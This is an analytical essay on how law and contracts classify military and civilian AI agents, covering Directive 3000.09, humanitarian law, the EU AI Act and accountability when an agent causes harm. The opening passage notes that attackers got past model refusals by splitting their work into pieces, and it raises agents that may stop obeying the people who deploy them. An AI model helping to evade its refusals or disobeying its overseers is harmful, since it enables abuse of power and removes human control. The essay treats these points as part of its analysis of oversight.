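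Agents can refuse orders too. A developer could train a model to reject unlawful orders, and then every copy would reject them, whereas a president can replace a reluctant colonel. This advantage lasts only as long as the leader can't retrain the model or buy another. Refusals can also be easy to avoid, as the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign showed by splitting up their work.

People may not be much of a check. Staff in the Australian benefits agency warned their superiors about Robodebt, but the scheme continued for years until legal challenges ended it. Plenty of coups have found enough willing soldiers. But Davidson and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on most people refusing. A few refusals may be enough to stop a plan that depends on secrecy or speed, and a system with no people in it has no one to refuse.

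Others point out that software can't surround a parliament. This makes a sudden coup by agents unlikely while armies consist mainly of people. This physical limit offers less protection against an elected leader who abuses ordinary powers, because tax audits, voter rolls, permits and surveillance are mostly office work, which software could help with.

Opponents, courts and other states will have agents as well, which could restore the balance. That depends on who gets the most capable systems, and a government could reserve those for itself. A leader who dismisses the human staff also loses the people who could check whether the agents were still obeying. That risk might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway, exposing everyone else to both the leader's unchecked power and agents that may no longer obey.

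The argument for this risk is based on history and a few experiments, so nobody can sensibly estimate its probability. Its early signs are easier to check than its final stage. If a president's office tells 40 tax inspectors to audit the same dozen journalists, one of them may refuse or call a newspaper. An agent given the same order may leave only a line in a log, so somebody the president can't dismiss must be able to read that log.

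## Recording the classification in law, contracts and responsibility

How a law or contract classifies a system often determines whether anyone has to keep such a log or test the system before using it. In the US armed forces, senior officials must approve many new autonomous weapons twice. Software that only proposes targets needs neither approval, even if it runs on the same model.

### How the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon

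The US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon in the usual way, as one that, once activated, needs no further input from "an operator" to choose and attack targets. The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that "human" had been removed, but this changes little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

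A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. For example, a drone sent to attack six tanks crossing a bridge is semi-autonomous if it can attack only those six, but autonomous if the officer lets it attack any tank of that model within 20 km.

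A tool that only suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, because an operator still selects the target. If the tool is software at a headquarters, it isn't a weapon system and the directive doesn't apply. If it is part of a missile battery, the directive applies, but the battery counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from senior review. Under the directive, the Pentagon's Agent Network therefore doesn't select targets, however much it narrows the commander's choice.

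The directive also excludes mines, cyber tools and unarmed vehicles, so it does not cover the landmine or the US Army's cyber agents.

When an autonomous weapon needs senior review, three officials must approve the project before formal development, and three must approve it again before forces receive the weapon. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks are exempt, which probably covers Patriot in auto-fire mode. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if the military need is urgent. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. If a supplier updates a weapon's model every few months, somebody has to decide which updates require a new review.

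The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. It also describes weapons that need no further human input and explains how to get them approved. The directive's wording therefore doesn't support a Pentagon official's claim, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop".

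### Changes to the directive in 2026

The 2023 text was still in force in June 2026, when President Trump ordered an update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and requires a yearly review after that. Anyone citing the directive should check whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that an earlier memo on AI, from January, "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. The memo doesn't seem to have changed the directive itself, because Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still described the requirement as part of the directive in June. But the memo could affect how strictly officials apply the directive.

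CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes changing the definition of an autonomous weapon. It argues that readers of the directive still picture a drone or a missile, while the decision to strike is moving into software that directs many drones at once. The new definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or in the software that commands one. Tools that only suggest targets would still be excluded.

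But CSIS also says that its change would cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include an agent that redirects a camera or delivers ammunition. The narrower wording is more useful, because reviewers who had to examine nearly every military agent would have less time for those that can fire weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the definitions over replacing them.

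Congress may go further than the directive. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the requirement for human judgement into law. NOTUS reports that the bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without such judgement. Planning tools are decision support, so this would cover systems the directive leaves out. The draft requires that operators be able to supervise the systems, according to Arms Control Today, but NOTUS found no detailed account of what the judgement should involve, so a headquarters might claim to comply by having an officer click "approve".

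### What humanitarian law requires

International humanitarian law, the law on how to fight wars, applies whether a system is classified as agentic or as decision support. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take precautions, such as verifying the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

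These duties belong to people. Blanchard and Bruun report wide agreement that people may use machines to help meet them but cannot hand responsibility over to the machines. The common view is that people must still be able to reasonably foresee and control what a weapon does.

An autonomous weapon makes this difficult because its user judges the attack before switching it on. Suppose a commander checks a road at six in the morning, sees only army trucks, and activates a weapon that will attack trucks there for four hours. At eight, farmers start driving to market. The commander judged the road correctly at six, but nobody checks it again before the weapon fires. Using the weapon for a shorter time, or on a road that civilians don't use, would reduce the risk to civilians.

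With a decision-support system, an officer can still look at the road, so the main worry is that the officer relies too much on the software. If the software gives a truck a 90% chance of being military, the officer still has to decide whether that is good enough on a market day, which the software may not take into account. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on such probabilities weakens the case-by-case care that the law requires. They note that the long debate on autonomous weapons has paid little attention to this question, so it offers no ready limit on how far an officer may rely on the software.

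The label also affects which systems lawyers examine in advance. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare would be lawful. This requirement clearly covers autonomous weapons, but whether it covers decision-support systems is less clear. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that it does if the software is built into a weapon platform or influences how forces use weapons. On that reading, a state bound by the protocol would have to review a targeting platform like Maven. This is the better reading, because software that adds a name to a target list can lead to a death even if it never controls a weapon.

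### The Geneva talks and decision support

Governments have debated autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade. The expert group there has been working on elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

The experts also have to choose among several phrases for the human role, some of which appear in a list on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in the Geneva talks. British military guidance refers to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how long a person should have to check a target or what information that person needs. Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, which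 was still a form of oversight.

The talks concern autonomous weapons, and no international forum is dedicated to military decision support. Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways in which governments could respond:

| Option | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons | Uses a decade of expertise on automated targeting and an existing forum | These talks have mostly avoided focusing on AI, and could end up covering too few systems or too many to discuss properly |
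| Hold separate talks | Leaves room for surveillance, human rights and lessons from civilian fields such as healthcare | Takes time, money and new research, and could produce rules that contradict those for weapons |
| Take no specific approach | Keeps wider discussions of military AI flexible | Probably yields general principles with few measures against particular risks |

Blanchard and Bruun think any of the three could be justified and recommend that governments consider separate talks. The case for separate talks is strong, because a group that already struggles to agree on weapons is poorly suited to cover supply planning and intelligence analysis too.

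Having no specific rules for weapons that need human approval is also risky. If future rules restrict only weapons that attack without human intervention, an armed force could avoid them by adding an officer who approves every attack. Separate talks could set standards for that officer's review. The two negotiating groups would need to share experts, because a Patriot battery can move from one set of rules to the other when its crew changes its operating mode.

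### Civilian law

The European Union's AI Act covers agents without naming them. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations and decisions. The definition therefore covers both a tool that recommends which benefit claims to refuse and an agent that refuses them.

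The Act's heaviest duties depend mainly on what a system is for. Software that helps an authority decide who receives a benefit can count as high-risk even if an official makes the final decision. People who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias. This approach gives more weight to advisory software than the Pentagon's directive does, and it avoids arguments about whether a product is "really" an agent.

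The Act's definition requires an AI system to infer how to produce its outputs, so a fixed formula like the one behind Australia's Robodebt scheme would probably fall outside it, despite the harm the scheme did. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a supply agent that is covered in a health ministry could be exempt in an army.

Singapore's framework of January 2026 deals specifically with agents. It asks organisations to choose suitable tasks for agents, limit the agents' tools and access to data, name the people responsible, and decide when a person must approve an action. It also asks them to test agents before use, monitor them afterwards, and tell users what the agents can do. These measures are a good basis for an assessor's questions because they concern permissions as well as the model. But the framework is voluntary,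 so a company breaks no rule by ignoring it.

In the United States, Congress has not passed a general law on who pays when an agent does something nobody intended. The question is hardest when the harm falls on a third party, such as the Philadelphia police, who had not hired Claude and had no contract with Anthropic that might have specified who should pay for a false tip. One answer would be to make developers liable for any harm their models do to outsiders.

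Making the developer pay is fair when the fault lies in the model's training, but less fair when a customer connects the model to a payment system, switches off the approvals and loses other people's money. To divide the cost sensibly, a court would need to know who gave the agent each permission.

### A one-page record

CSIS proposes six questions for classifying agents in defence: where the system sits in the workflow, what authority people have delegated to it, which people and agents it works with, who is accountable, how earlier choices shape its output, and which human routines it disrupts. The answers can fit on a page. The example below describes an invented agent that manages an army brigade's fuel.

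**System:** fuel agent, using the model version of 1 November 2026. It can read stock reports, reserve trucks and message drivers.

The system is classified as an agent because it chooses which records to consult and which transfers to make. It makes small transfers itself and advises on everything else.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place in workflow | Reads reports from six depots, drafts a daily fuel plan for the duty officer, and sends orders for small transfers straight to drivers |
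| Delegated authority | May move up to 5,000 litres at a time between depots on cleared routes. Needs the duty officer's approval for larger transfers, new routes, or any transfer that leaves a unit with less than three days' fuel. Cannot buy fuel |
| Teaming | Works with one duty officer and two clerks per shift. Receives routes from a separate planning agent and cannot create other agents |
| Accountability | The logistics chief answers for the limits, the duty officer for each approval, and the supplier for software faults and unannounced updates |
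| Time | Stock figures may be 12 hours old. The supplier set the fuel forecasts in 2025 from peacetime exercises. The brigade reviews this record after every model update, and by 1 March at the latest |
| Human practice | Clerks used to phone every depot each morning and often caught wrong figures. They now phone two depots, chosen at random |

Filling in the page can expose problems that a test of the model would miss. The entry on time shows that the forecasts may be too low for a war. The entry on human practice shows that the brigade has largely given up an independent check on the stock figures.

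The assessor can also question what is on the page. If one of the six depots is near a disputed border, fuel trucks arriving there could look like preparation for an attack, even if the agent is only topping up a tank. The brigade should then require approval for every transfer to that depot, however small.

CSIS would require vendors to supply a "capability sheet" when they bid for a contract. A vendor can describe the agent's tools and what the agent can do with them, but the buyer has to complete the record, because only the brigade knows who will be on duty and what the clerks used to check. CSIS also suggests that advisory tools with little autonomy may need less thorough evaluation. That would be a mistake for targeting software, since Lavender was officially an advisory tool.

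The contract should then fix the entries that a supplier could change. The White House memorandum already tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a clause would stop the fuel agent's supplier from replacing the model without approval, and would stop any supplier from switching off a system over objections to how the armed forces were using it.

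Suppliers can instead try to limit those uses by contract, which gives the definition of an autonomous weapon commercial consequences. Human Rights Watch reports that Anthropic refused to let its models be used in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI then accepted a contract that allows "any lawful use". If a contract excludes fully autonomous weapons, the parties can disagree about whether a system with a hurried human reviewer counts as one, but under a contract that allows any lawful use, that question matters only where the law itself makes that distinction.

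### Who is responsible when an agent acts

Suppose the fuel agent moves 4,000 litres out of a depot that supplies a field hospital's generator. The stock report is 11 hours old, and the depot has since issued most of its fuel. The hospital loses power and a patient dies. The duty officer never saw the transfer because it was below the limit. The clerks had phoned two other depots that morning. The supplier's software worked as specified, and the logistics chief could not have predicted this transfer.

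*Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, makes the best-known argument that such cases leave nobody to blame. It is about weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow argues that it is unfair to blame programmers for a choice they did not make and could not control, or commanders for an action they could not predict. He argues that blaming the machine makes no sense either, because nobody can punish it in a way that matters to it. He concludes that using such weapons in war would be unethical.

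Blanchard and Bruun describe two practical difficulties that make the problem worse. Investigators may be unable to explain why a complex system produced a particular output, and the system's behaviour usually reflects decisions by many people, from designers to users. Both also affect decision-support systems. If software influenced a target list weeks before an attack, investigators may struggle to work out how the decision came about.

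The main reply is that delegating a task is a decision, and the person who makes it remains answerable for it. The logistics chief couldn't foresee the transfer from the hospital's depot, but could foresee that stock figures would sometimes be out of date. The chief still let the agent rely on them without a call to the depot. People judge a shipping company in much the same way if it sends out a captain with old charts and the ship hits a rock.

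This reply works well for the duty to explain what happened, compensate the victims and correct the fault, but less well for punishment. If the chief had taken every reasonable precaution and the agent had still done something unprecedented, the army could owe the patient's family compensation without anyone deserving blame. The gap is wider in criminal law, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an officer who honestly believed a false identification may have had neither. Sparrow therefore identifies a real problem with punishment, but his argument doesn't show that nobody has to answer for the harm.

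A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the department holds "the human operator and the chain of command" responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. This rightly rules out blaming the software. But an operator with only a few seconds to decide and no independent information has little control, and could be blamed for a superior's decision to allow so little time. The Senate committee's draft handles this better because it would require the department to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Anyone who designed a job that made this impossible would then share the blame for the results.

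A strike early in the war with Iran shows why investigators need to look beyond the operator. US forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that their data labelled a military facility. NOTUS reports that the data were apparently out of date. How much AI contributed is not publicly established. If the label was wrong, an inquiry would need to ask who was supposed to update it, whether the officers who approved the strike could have seen a recent picture, and who decided how much time they had. The same questions would apply if an agent had put the school on the target list.

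Responsibility is easiest to assign before anything goes wrong. The logistics chief can sign off on the fuel agent's limits, and the supplier can agree in writing to announce every update. If nobody will sign for a permission, the brigade has good reason not to give it to the agent.
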